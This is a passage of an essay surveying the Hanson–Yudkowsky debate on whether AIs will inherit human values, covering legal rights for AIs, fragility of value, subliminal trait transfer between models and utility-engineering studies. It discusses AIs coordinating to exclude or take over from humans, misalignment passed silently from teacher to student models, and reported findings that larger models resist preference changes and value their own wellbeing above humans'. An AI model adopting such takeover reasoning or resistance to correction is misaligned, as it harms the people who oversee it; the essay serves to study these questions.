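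But L is large only if robbing humans makes AIs less secure. Yudkowsky had already questioned this in 2008, while arguing with Hanson over whether selfish agents could sustain an economy. He said he feared even a takeoff shared among many AIs because they "would have no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out". He thought AIs could trust one another's dealings more easily than selfish humans can, since an AI could monitor all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code.

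*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, develops this reply. If you see a farmer take eggs from a hen, you don't conclude that he will rob you next. AIs could likewise consistently respect one another's property and ignore ours. They might also check one another's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. Humans could not safely take part in such arrangements.

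The same page describes a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running over a board marked with options. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the real power there, though they can't say when or how the change would happen. The comparison counts against the idea that legal title alone is enough to keep control. It is a little unfair to Hanson's later scenario, in which humans keep a small share of a huge economy. The mice might well keep a few fields if taking them would upset arrangements that the city's people valued.

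A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by pointing out that clever people could band together against everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one side. AIs might be equally divided. This is a good reason not to assume a single AI conspiracy, but humans could lose their property without one. European settlers in North America fought one another and still took land from the people who already lived there, while settler courts protected the settlers' titles.

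The strength of Assadi's argument therefore depends largely on what grounds AIs could use to exclude humans. The argument has real force if they excluded humans for being slow and out of date, because each AI would have to worry that newer models would eventually make it out of date too. The worry would be much smaller if they excluded humans for being biological, since no AI could ever be excluded for that reason. Hanson's comparison with retirement has a similar weakness. Workers protect pensions partly because they expect to grow old, whereas AIs don't expect to become human.

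Hanson also accepted in 2008 that law has limits, and thought future agents would not enforce a system that gave most income to a few "ancients", his word for people who had survived from earlier times. He thought they would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, because this helped keep the peace. Even a tiny fraction of the future's income, he thought, would be plenty to live on. Yudkowsky asked him to explain exactly how a poor majority of AIs would come to reject a system that favored the ancients, and Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it.

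The question is awkward for Hanson because humans now own nearly everything. By his own account, that arrangement would not last if AIs came to make up most of the population. The transition could still be peaceful if AIs created so much new wealth that our share became tiny without anybody taking what we had. But if AIs can throw out a legal system that burdens them too much, the law protects us only as long as leaving us alone burdens them little. Carlsmith similarly complains that Hanson too readily assumes that legal and social incentives will still bind AIs once they hold most of the hard power.

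Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, doubt that existing law would keep the peace even at the start. They use game theory to argue that humans and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would do better under peace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gets 3 under peace and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim 0. Each side then gets 4 instead of 3 by attacking if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks.

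Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. An AI that can own things and trade has more to gain from peace. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 5 in the example, a side that expected peace would no longer want to attack. A side that expected an attack would still want to, so the rights would help only if each side trusted the other not to attack. If the AIs became strong enough to gain 6 from a successful attack, they would want to attack even if they expected humanity to keep the peace.

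On this view, our legal system protects us only if we first extend it to AIs. Assadi adds that property rights would give companies a commercial reason to work on their AIs' values, because a company would have to persuade its AIs to hand over part of their wages to cover the cost of training and running them. If he is right, even a scheme based on law would work better with AIs that had some goodwill towards the people who made them.

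### Whether AIs are our descendants

Neither the market nor the law ensures that AIs will want what we want. Hanson is fairly relaxed about this, and he gave one of his main reasons in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Quillette* that takes its title from Moravec's phrase. He says AIs will "literally" be our descendants. His argument goes like this:

1. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants.
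2. For at least the last ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA.
3. People are giving AIs tendencies to express and value parts of this culture, such as laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty.
4. AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help build.
5. So AIs will carry our genes and be our descendants.

Hanson says that natural selection generally favours instincts that lead creatures to favour their descendants, even very different ones. If our instincts lead us to fight AIs because they are strange, he says, that is a "huge evolutionary mistake".

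The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that this definition muddles genes with memes, the units of culture that people pass on by learning. The post accepts that AIs will probably inherit our memes, but says they won't inherit our DNA without considerable effort to preserve it. What benefits one lineage can harm the other. If AIs spread at the expense of human children, our culture might gain descendants while our DNA lost them, so hostility to AIs could be one lineage resisting competition from another rather than an evolutionary mistake.

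Another problem with Hanson's definition is that it counts whatever codes for *behaviour* as "genes". An AI that laughed and made friends only because this helped it make money would still carry our "genes" and could pass the same habits on. We could therefore call it a descendant without learning anything about its motives.

It is also unclear why anyone should base their choices on what natural selection favors. One critic asks why a therapsid, a long-extinct relative of mammals, should have cared whether there would be mice in 200 million years. Most parents who love their children are not trying to spread their genes, and they would not feel much better about losing their children to a virus if the virus carried some of the family's DNA.

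Hanson also compares AIs to people who might one day live in space. He thinks it would be silly to ban emigration on the grounds that space is so large that its people would eventually dominate Earth, because nobody lives there yet and the future settlers will be descendants of people on Earth. He agrees with Yudkowsky that humans are just one kind of mind in "a vast space of possible minds", but he expects AIs to spread through the rest of it as our descendants.

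The analogy assumes that what we care about can carry over to AIs. Settlers on Mars would still have human brains. In Lantz's account, Hanson told Grace that fans of *Star Trek* and of *Star Wars* could both gain from expanding into mind space, since some AIs would take each side. Grace objected that minds might change so much during the expansion that they no longer cared about either. Hanson replied that ChatGPT already cares about such things because we made it care. Grace said it could briefly pretend to. Hanson answered that its descendants would really care, which repeats the prediction about resemblance. His case for welcoming AIs is much more attractive if that prediction is true.

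### How much change should we accept?

In a 2008 discussion of Hanson's expectation that values would keep changing, Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson would regard any such changes as a disaster. He also asked what good thing in Hanson's future would come about even if almost nobody valued it for its own sake. If the answer was "nothing", he said, the universe Hanson described would be empty of value, and we should take almost any risk to prevent it.

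Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. His only example, the change in how ems might feel about dying, was mild. Separating forecasts from wishes is reasonable, but Yudkowsky had asked what Hanson wanted. Hanson did not name a change he would refuse to accept.

Hanson's later answer starts from history. In his conversation with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, he lists changes in us that people from the distant past would dislike. We no longer worship their gods or respect their family lines, we talk back to authority, and we put romance ahead of duty to family. He thinks argument had little to do with these changes and that people mostly went along with a changing world. He also thinks that if our ancestors had no right to stop us from becoming what we are, we have no better right to control our descendants.

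Mowshowitz doubts that the ancients would have been so unhappy. He expects an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock and see a lot of good in our world, and says he would mostly be fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. He attributes this to particular features of biological humans, which an AI need not share.

Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson overestimates the ancients' horror, but he is more interested in what would follow if Hanson were right. Our being glad that the Greeks didn't control our values proves little, because almost any creature is glad to have the values it has. Future beings that wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we hadn't interfered. Carlsmith thinks a better test is whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they had left us alone. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, it would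 have been a mistake by his own standards to stop later generations from abolishing it.

Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he denies that reason drove the changes. He seems to be saying that the Greeks would have been horrified by us even after careful thought, and also that we should let the future go its own way, as they did. Carlsmith thinks this would lead to a future that would horrify us after careful thought. He argues that if human values would drift that far without AI, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over it, including over future humans. He admits this conclusion makes him uncomfortable, and he credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

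Hanson also charges that people fear AIs out of prejudice against outsiders. Carlsmith replies that some differences justify fear. If you don't like murder and your neighbour Bob does, it isn't bigotry to want to keep Bob from gaining power. So we can't judge whether fear of AIs is prejudice until we know how they will differ from us.

In more recent exchanges with readers, Hanson has asked why people who accept that their biological descendants won't share their values are pickier about digital minds. The usual answer is that human minds and emotions limit the cultures our biological descendants can invent, and digital minds have no such limits by default. Hanson replies that the range of values humans can come up with is "plenty terrifying enough". This is true, and a good reason not to trust a future just because humans run it. But a wider range could contain much worse values and a smaller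 proportion of good ones.

Hanson says his main criterion is whether digital minds are free to evolve their own culture. He doesn't expect such minds to exterminate us, pointing out that industrial societies have not exterminated traditional farmers and that farmers did not exterminate all foragers. A critic answered that foragers survived mainly in places farmers could not easily reach or did not want. Foragers were also the same species as farmers and could join them, marry them and learn their trade, but humans might not be able to do the equivalent with AIs.

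His tolerance also comes from fear of stagnation. In Lantz's paraphrase, he worries that a civilisation frightened of change would coordinate globally to prevent it, stay in one solar system and slowly decay, and he prefers an expanding future even if its inhabitants have values very different from ours. Grace asked about a middle course, in which people delay some changes to gain more influence over what future minds will value. Hanson doubted that this would make any difference in the long run. If he is right, whether the first AIs resembled us would also make little difference in the long run.

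## How accurate and lasting inherited values must be

If Hanson is right about the long run, even perfect inheritance of human motives would only delay the outcome that Yudkowsky fears. So a descent objector has to show that the first powerful AIs will get some of their motives from us, that these motives will be close enough to ours, and that they will last. Yudkowsky thinks they would have to be very close, and that an ordinary AI project would probably fail to preserve its AI's values even if they were decent at the start.

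### The fragility of value

In his 2009 post *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to judge and revise their morals, such as a distrust of rules that favour whoever wrote them.

Yudkowsky argues for this by taking away one part of human value at a time. A mind with nearly all our values but no boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might know which feelings people enjoy most but not that those feelings should be about something real, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. He admits he doesn't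 know whether this third mind is possible.

LessWrong's *Complexity of value* separates fragility from complexity, the claim that no short list of rules captures what people care about. It explains fragility with a telephone number: dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. The analogy is a little too strong, because every digit of a telephone number is essential, whereas Yudkowsky says only that more than one possible loss would ruin the future. A mind with all our values except a love of puns would probably still be a good heir.

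*In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of the most important human qualities, though Yudkowsky calls making such a list a fool's errand. He says that losing any one of them would mean losing most of the future's expected value, but that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few. This helps the descent objectors, because it suggests that a rather inaccurate copy of human values might do if its errors left these qualities intact.

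Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would get these qualities by luck. In the comments on the fragility post, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, he rates an evolved alien's chance of having something like pleasure and pain as high, our kind of boredom as medium, and a sense of humour as low. For an AI that arose from self-improving code, or that foolish programmers built, he lowers the first two ratings to medium and low. One reader complained that he gave no reasons for the ratings. But the ratings do depend on how each mind came about, which is the comparison descent objectors ask for.

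A small error in values does so much damage in these examples because nothing limits the mind that has it. If one of a town's hundred landowners cares nothing for parks, he will build on his own land, but the parks on everyone else's land will survive. If he owns the whole town, he will build on all of it as long as the land has any other use. One commenter agreed that the relentless pursuit of slightly wrong values would probably produce a dull universe, but added that only an AI with an overwhelming advantage over everything else could pursue them so relentlessly. Fragility is therefore a much bigger problem after a local takeoff than in Hanson's crowded economy, although competition might erode the same values more slowly.

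Another commenter worried that the argument also applies to people. Human moralities differ, so an AI that accurately combined all of them might still create a future that horrifies many of us. Yudkowsky's 2006 argument about complex adaptations may partly answer this worry. If nearly all humans have the same mental machinery, they probably share the parts whose loss would matter most, and differ mainly in how they weigh and apply them.

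### Values that have always changed

Goertzel doubts that human value is fragile, because it has already changed so much. Hanson wrote in the comments that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with their overall conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values, or whether good values were unlikely only in the stage after ours. Yudkowsky replied that the path evolution took looks fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. His reply explains why we approve of our own origins without giving any reason to expect that we would approve of what comes next.

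Yudkowsky accepts that human values have changed and is glad they have. In a post included in his published debate with Hanson, he writes that people once treated slavery and the deaths of infants as part of the plan and no longer do. We also think medieval peasants should have had more dignity than they would have thought to ask for. So he can't mean that every change in values would be ruinous.

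His view makes more sense if we separate people's moral opinions from what they use to form them. He says that improving human morals requires a criterion of improvement, and that ours exists only in our brains. A commenter described how this might work. Evolution gave us conflicting values, and as people reflect or face new situations, they notice the conflicts and some values win. A slaveholder's son who turned against slavery may have felt both loyalty to his family and sympathy for the people it owned, and sympathy won. If he had been born without sympathy, he would have had no such conflict.

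History shows that human moral opinions can change a great deal while human brains stay much the same. It provides little evidence about what happens when the brain changes too. But it does weaken the case for copying our values very exactly, because an heir with the means to improve on our present opinions would not need the opinions themselves. Copying those means would be enough, though nobody knows how much of a human mind that would involve.

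Some lost values might also come back. One commenter pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with a function of 8,000 parts, and that if they were all deleted, engineers could write an equally good function by working from the aim of winning at chess. The commenter thought human values were likewise implementation details that serve a simpler goal. Another reader answered that if Deep Blue had loved those parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster. The reply seems right about most of what people care about. Parents, for example, don't love their children as a means of spreading genes. Thrift and punctuality are more like the parts of Deep Blue's function, since a mind that lost them but kept other human aims would probably rediscover their usefulness.

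### How many features have to survive

An invented example makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose human values consist of 100 features, and that an AI copies each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all 100 survive is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006.

The AI will lose five features on average, and the probability that at least 90 survive is the sum of the chances of losing none, one, two and so on up to ten:

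P(at least 90) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100−k), for k from 0 to 10, ≈ 0.99.

If every feature is essential, this copying process will almost certainly fail, but it will almost certainly succeed if any 90 features are enough. Two people who agree on how accurately AIs inherit human values could therefore still disagree about whether to be afraid.

Yudkowsky's short list suggests a third standard, under which three particular features must survive and the rest matter much less. If each has a 0.95 chance of surviving, the probability that all three do is 0.95^3, or about 0.86. This is far better than 0.006, but the future would still be ruined about one time in seven.

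The results are much worse if AIs build other AIs and each generation copies only the one before it. If lost features never return, the average number left after n generations is 100 × 0.95^n, which is about 60 after ten.

| What has to survive | Probability after one copy | Probability after ten copies in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 features | 0.006 | Practically zero |
| Any 90 features | 0.99 | Practically zero |
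| Three particular features | 0.86 | 0.21 |

For an average of 95 out of 100 features to survive ten generations, each copy would need to be about 99.5 per cent accurate. Accuracy that seems excellent for a single AI may therefore be inadequate for a long line of them.

Going back to human sources each time stops the losses from compounding, so the tenth generation would have 95 features on average, just like the first. But each generation would still have a one-in-seven chance of lacking at least one of the three essential features, and the chance that at least one of ten generations does is about 79 per cent. People could then try again with a fresh copy in the next generation, but only if the faulty one has not already done something irreversible and does not stop them.

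The assumption of independence is probably wrong as well. A process that missed sympathy would probably also miss guilt and forgiveness. If errors cluster like this, the average loss can stay at five features while both near-perfect copies and very bad ones become more common. Features might also be distorted rather than lost, as when concern for people's happiness turns into concern for how often they smile.

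### Drift followed by frozen values

In Yudkowsky's default case from 2008, an AI's values drift as it alters itself and then freeze for good. This is a version of the chain in which people cannot repair the losses after the values freeze. In the invented example, an AI that learned to protect its values after one revision would permanently keep about 95 features, and one that took ten revisions to learn would keep about 60.

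He wants the builders of a Friendly AI to avoid the drift altogether. Their AI would never make a change that might alter its values, and this guarantee would have to hold through a billion successive self-modifications. The guarantee has to be this strict because small risks add up over that many changes. If each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of spoiling the AI's values, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent. The guarantee would cover the criterion by which the AI chooses its actions, not the consequences of those actions in the outside world.

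In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Phil Goetz asked why the values should freeze at all, and whether it was because the AI would no longer have any competition. He suggested planning for an ecology of many AIs that never settles on one set of values. Another commenter objected that this would only add randomness. Goetz replied that you can do without randomness only once you understand what you are searching through, and that Yudkowsky wanted to replace the evolution of values without knowing what it was optimising. Goetz's proposal would avoid locking in one AI's mistake, but values would keep drifting, and he did not explain what would keep bringing them back to anything humans care about.

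The freeze also assumes that the AI will want to work out what its goals are. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that it would, because later changes are unlikely to preserve a goal that is only implicit in a complicated program. *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a later discussion post, questions whether this applies to an AI whose makers never gave it an explicit goal-directed design. A comment on this problem, *We humans don't exhibit a lot of goal-directed behavior*, adds that a lobotomised person can have a normal IQ without being very goal-directed. An AI that programmers cobbled together from shallow insights might be similar, and might never stabilise its values.

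The commenter nevertheless concluded, after discussing it with another reader, that such an AI could destroy humanity "just fine". This seems right, since an AI that is powerful and careless even briefly can do permanent harm. An AI that never freezes leaves more room for correction, but any good values it inherited are not secure either.

Another commenter in the 2008 thread asked how we know that human goodness "scales". The worry is that even an AI that copied our values perfectly might behave monstrously, because people developed those values while they had only human powers. Copying the values accurately or freezing them would not help. This worry is a reason to want values that can still develop after the AI becomes powerful, which is hard to combine with a guarantee that they will never change.

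### What one AI passes on to another

Developers already train some AI models on the output of others, a method called distillation. They usually do this to pass on useful skills, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can also pass on unintended traits, even through data that seems unrelated to them. They called this subliminal learning and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

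Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the basic experiment, which goes like this:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They throw out every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
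4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions and collecting 100 answers to each.

A student model often takes on its teacher's preference. In the best-known case, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced numbers under an instruction to love owls, and a second copy trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. Nief and colleagues tested the open model Qwen with wolves. Under Qwen's standard opening instruction, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent. The share reached 97.9 per cent when the opening instruction told the model it was ChatGPT.

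Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its network's activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. As the student learns to produce similar numbers, its activity shifts in nearly the same direction. Because the two networks began as copies, the shift that changes the numbers also changes the student's favourite animal. In a network with different internal wiring, the same numbers may have no connection with animals.

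This explains why the effect depends so much on teacher and student starting from the same base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how strict this requirement is, using small models whose origins they could vary. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19 per cent beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. So a shared base isn't strictly necessary, but very little of the preference passed through the numbers without one.

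Traits pass more easily between unrelated models when the training material is richer. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) reports transferring a favourable attitude to Catholicism, New York City or Stalin between model families through normal-looking text. Tang and colleagues also trained student models on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, and found that students built on the same model as the teacher then had no consistent advantage.

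These results fit the descent objection's comparison with parents and offspring fairly well, except that the parents are AIs. A model can resemble its predecessor in ways that nobody chose, and checking the data for suspicious content may not prevent this. But no AI has a human brain as its base model, so the experiments with numbers don't show a similar way for human values to pass into an AI unnoticed. At best, this kind of inheritance could preserve human values that an earlier AI had already acquired in some other way.

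Transfer is also patchy. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* counts 7 successes among the 18 animals in the original results, with cats and penguins among the successes and dogs and lions among the failures. Blank and colleagues found that traits fail to transfer when the teacher's internal shift has little effect on the model's preferences, which is unrelated to how much anyone cares about the trait. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), related traits can also transfer along with the intended one, so copying errors are probably not independent, although the invented example assumed they were. Skills also transfer imperfectly. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions became better at counting letters. It beat a control that scored 26.6 per cent but remained far below the teacher's 97.6 per cent, and a student with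 a different base model gained practically nothing.

Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect fragile. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers had seen Qwen's standard opening instruction during training, and when they removed that instruction for the test, the share fell to 12.9 per cent. They also found that the effect appeared under LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on to the network, but vanished when they retrained the entire network. Feng (2026) disputes this second finding in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*. Feng produced the effect with add-ons of every size and with full retraining by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. Tang and colleagues also obtained it with full retraining. The effect therefore seems to be real, but a trait that depends on the opening instruction is not securely inherited.

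The owl experiments also don't show that students acquire a motive. They measure students' answers to questions, and a model could name owls as its favourite animal without having any tendency to protect them. Work on misalignment, which here means a tendency to give harmful or untruthful answers, is closer to what Yudkowsky worries about. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give bad advice in areas such as medicine and finance, then had them teach students on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned too, even when they wrote all the training text themselves and the teacher only scored their words. Changing the training data altered how much misalignment the students acquired, but the teacher determined which kinds of task it affected most.

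Testing the teacher's preferences may not reveal how strongly it will pass them on. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could transmit them to very different degrees, depending on how the documents that gave them the preference expressed it. Developers who checked an AI's values before using it to train a successor could therefore still be surprised by the successor's values.

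Askin and colleagues also found that misalignment could be undone. Training on good answers from almost any one topic and task restored good behaviour across the others, as did learning from an aligned teacher. This counts against the assumption that lost features never return. However, the researchers had started with well-behaved models and misaligned them only shortly before restoring them, so much of the earlier training may have survived. A model at the end of a long line of faulty copies might have much less left to restore, and its developers would still need a trustworthy teacher and some way to recognise one.

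## Inheritance through training on human text

One AI can pass human values on to the next only if it has them, and today's AIs would most obviously get them from human writing. Language models learn from far more of it than anyone could read in a lifetime. If a machine could acquire human motives without anyone building them in, training on this text seems the most likely way.

### How a language model learns from people

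Pretraining comes first. The training program shows the network a passage of text up to some point, and the network gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then checks which token the author really wrote and adjusts the network's connection strengths slightly, so that this token becomes more probable. It does this for hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The aim is to reduce the loss, which is

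loss = − Σ log P(token t | all earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over every token in the text. With natural logarithms, a token to which the network gave an even chance adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it gave a chance of one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

Predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge about people. If a woman in a story finds her husband's letters to someone else, a network must have learned something about marriage and jealousy to predict her next words well. So pretraining transmits knowledge of what people value. It also makes human behaviour available, because a program can use the network to write by repeatedly choosing a likely next token and adding it to the text.

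Motives are harder to judge, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities a network assigns to the text. Suppose one network predicted a widow's letter through something like grief, and another did it through something like bookkeeping. If both assigned the same probabilities, they would have the same loss, so the loss would not steer training toward either one.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any kind of text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start by training it on examples of good conversations. They then reward good answers, as judged by people, other AI models or, for mathematics and programming problems, automatic checks. This makes similar answers more likely. Rewards might also create motives, since a network that is repeatedly rewarded for reaching some result could come to pursue that result. But it might not be the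 result the developers intended, just as a child punished for stealing might learn only to avoid getting caught.

### The case for a small part of mind space

The modern descent argument dates from the spring of 2023, when language models had become impressive and Yudkowsky was giving interviews about doom. Jacob Cannell, who has written a good deal about brains and neural networks, starts from distillation. The argument of Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, goes roughly like this:

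1. Given enough examples of what goes into a neural network and what comes out, one can train a second network to imitate it without ever looking inside.
2. Human brains are neural networks, and the internet holds an enormous record of what they have produced.
3. So training a network on the internet partly distils human minds into it.
4. So the width of mind space is irrelevant, because AIs made this way will land near us.

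Cannell says that he and others predicted the results well in advance. The language models of the time wrote poems and code, had trouble multiplying large numbers, and responded to flattery, much as people do. Trouble with multiplication is weak evidence of inheritance, since many systems unlike people might share it. Responding to flattery is harder to explain without human ancestry, though a model could do so simply because flattered people in its training text tend to become more obliging.

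He thinks the argument defeats Yudkowsky's argument that AIs will have bad values by default, but does not show that they will have good ones. He still thinks AI is obviously dangerous because "we are dangerous", and if it destroys humanity, he expects it to do so by slowly out-competing people in the economy.

Human text records only part of the minds that produced it. When developers distil one model into another, they can give the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, whereas a human author's text contains only the word she chose and leaves out much of what moved her. Training text also comes from many very different people, and a network that has to predict all of them equally well is not a copy of any one of them. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion tokens' worth of experience while growing up, and that GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand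 times as much.

A few weeks earlier, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent, had challenged Yudkowsky's picture of mind space as a giant sphere with all the humans in one tiny corner. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) argues that real things with many measurable features hardly ever fill the space of possibilities evenly, but cluster in thin strands with large gaps between them. He expects the minds that people could build soon to do the same, which would make the size of the whole space a poor guide to how much those minds will differ from ours.

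Pope thinks few learning methods work well. Researchers have tried networks that edit their own connections, simulated evolution and many other schemes, mostly with disappointing results. The successful approach has been a great deal of prediction followed by a little learning from reward. Pope believes the brain learns in roughly the same way, although most of the researchers were not trying to copy it. The range of training data is also narrow. Nearly all of it is human text, and much of that comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In Hanson's terms, Pope thinks that content will shape AIs more than architecture does. If so, the detached lever fallacy is less of a threat, because developers may end up with roughly the right kind of learner anyway.

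He supports this with two findings about neural networks. Researchers have joined parts of models from separate training runs and found that the parts work together, and they have trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40. These findings suggest that similar training gives similar networks, but they don't show that the networks resemble people.

Pope also rejects Yudkowsky's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet we ended up wanting ice cream. Pope replies that evolution could only set what our brains find rewarding, while training adjusts the thinking network directly. He finds our desire for ice cream unsurprising, because evolution made sugar and fat rewarding. As far as he can tell, the lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, because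 they often don't know exactly what their reward system favours.

In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel has since made a broader version of the same case. He says that AGIs will emerge from a joint system of people and computers and will not be "random digital minds". All three men make claims about the process that produces AIs, which is where the mind-space argument is weakest.

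### Predicting people and being like them

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue about the training process. Their fullest answer is *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They return there to the example of drunkenness, with an excellent actress who has to predict what each of the drunks in a particular bar will say. They argue that learning to do this wouldn't make her drunk. If somebody kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, an adjustment that really made her drunk would muddle her. She would start confusing one drunk with another, and whoever was adjusting her brain would learn not to do it again.

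They also argue that people are a misleading guide to language models. A person can predict an angry friend by imagining being him, but only because they have the same kind of brain. A language model starts out unlike everyone it has to predict, so it cannot do this. It also has to consider several possibilities at once, which is unlike living through one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even a model trained only on humanity's kindest remarks would just be giving a performance, though they admit it might make them cry.

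The argument about interference seems right for drunkenness, but it doesn't apply to kindness. Being drunk makes people worse at predicting, whereas a kind actress can play a murderer as well as a cruel one can. Training for prediction would therefore create no pressure to remove kindness from a network that had it. It wouldn't obviously create pressure to add kindness either, so this part of the argument adds little to what can be inferred about the network's motives from the loss function.

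The actress also had a life before she took the job. She has her own friends and reasons for wanting the part, and we imagine these behind the performance. A network begins with random connection strengths, so any motives behind its mask must have come from training, which consisted largely of human text. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that training can produce motives that nobody in the text ever had. They do say that what lies behind the mask is unknown, but they add that it isn't very human-like, and the example of the actress can't establish that.

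*If AIs are trained on human data* concedes to the descent objection that human data makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts, "but this doesn't help much". A million monkeys at typewriters are much more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typing errors corrected, than the complete works of Shakespeare, but they will still never produce either. Similarly, an AI's drives might be related to something like our idea of friendship and still differ from it enough to be disastrous.

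This comparison assumes the point in dispute, that training on human text is like monkeys trying to type *Hamlet*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complains that the whole book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. Cannell's distillation is also partly an analogy, but people can now run experiments on the minds in question.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

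If language models only repeated scraps of what people have written, their preferences should be inconsistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this on 23 models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made each model choose between two at a time. They repeated each question with the options in both orders, then looked for a set of utilities, or scores, that would explain the choices.

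Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is one unit higher and the two variances add up to one, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

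The scores explained the choices of large models better than those of small ones. A small model might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but in the largest models such cycles occurred less than 1 per cent of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome that had the highest score for that model more than 60 per cent of the time.

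Larger models also had more similar preferences, even when different companies had made them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause, but they did not test this. If Pope's argument is right, we should expect such convergence. The models also shared at least one human habit, hyperbolic discounting, in which a month's delay matters much more if it starts today than if it starts in two years. The larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by physical force.

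Other preferences fit Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that AIs will turn out strange. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked outright, it might well deny preferring one country's people to another's. Larger models were also less inclined to accept changes to their preferences, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

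It is also unclear whose values the models had inherited. Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' preferences on 150 proposals for American policy with those of politicians. Most of the models clustered closely together, while the politicians were spread between left and right, though the comparison is rough because another language model played the politicians. Internet text contains every shade of political opinion, so something in training must have narrowed the range, perhaps the selection of text or the taste of the fairly small number of people who direct post-training. The researchers also trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly simulated from census data, which reduced its political bias even on new questions. Developers can apparently overwrite a good deal of what a model inherits from its text.

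All of this concerns what models choose when asked. Mazeika and colleagues think the utilities increasingly guide what models do, but naming a painting doesn't require a model to give anything up.

### Whether the preferences move them to do anything

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, came closer to testing motives. If you offer a person who loves dolphins a chance to save some by writing a good essay, she may well write a better one than she would to save wasps. Zhou and Ackerman set up the same test for seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2:

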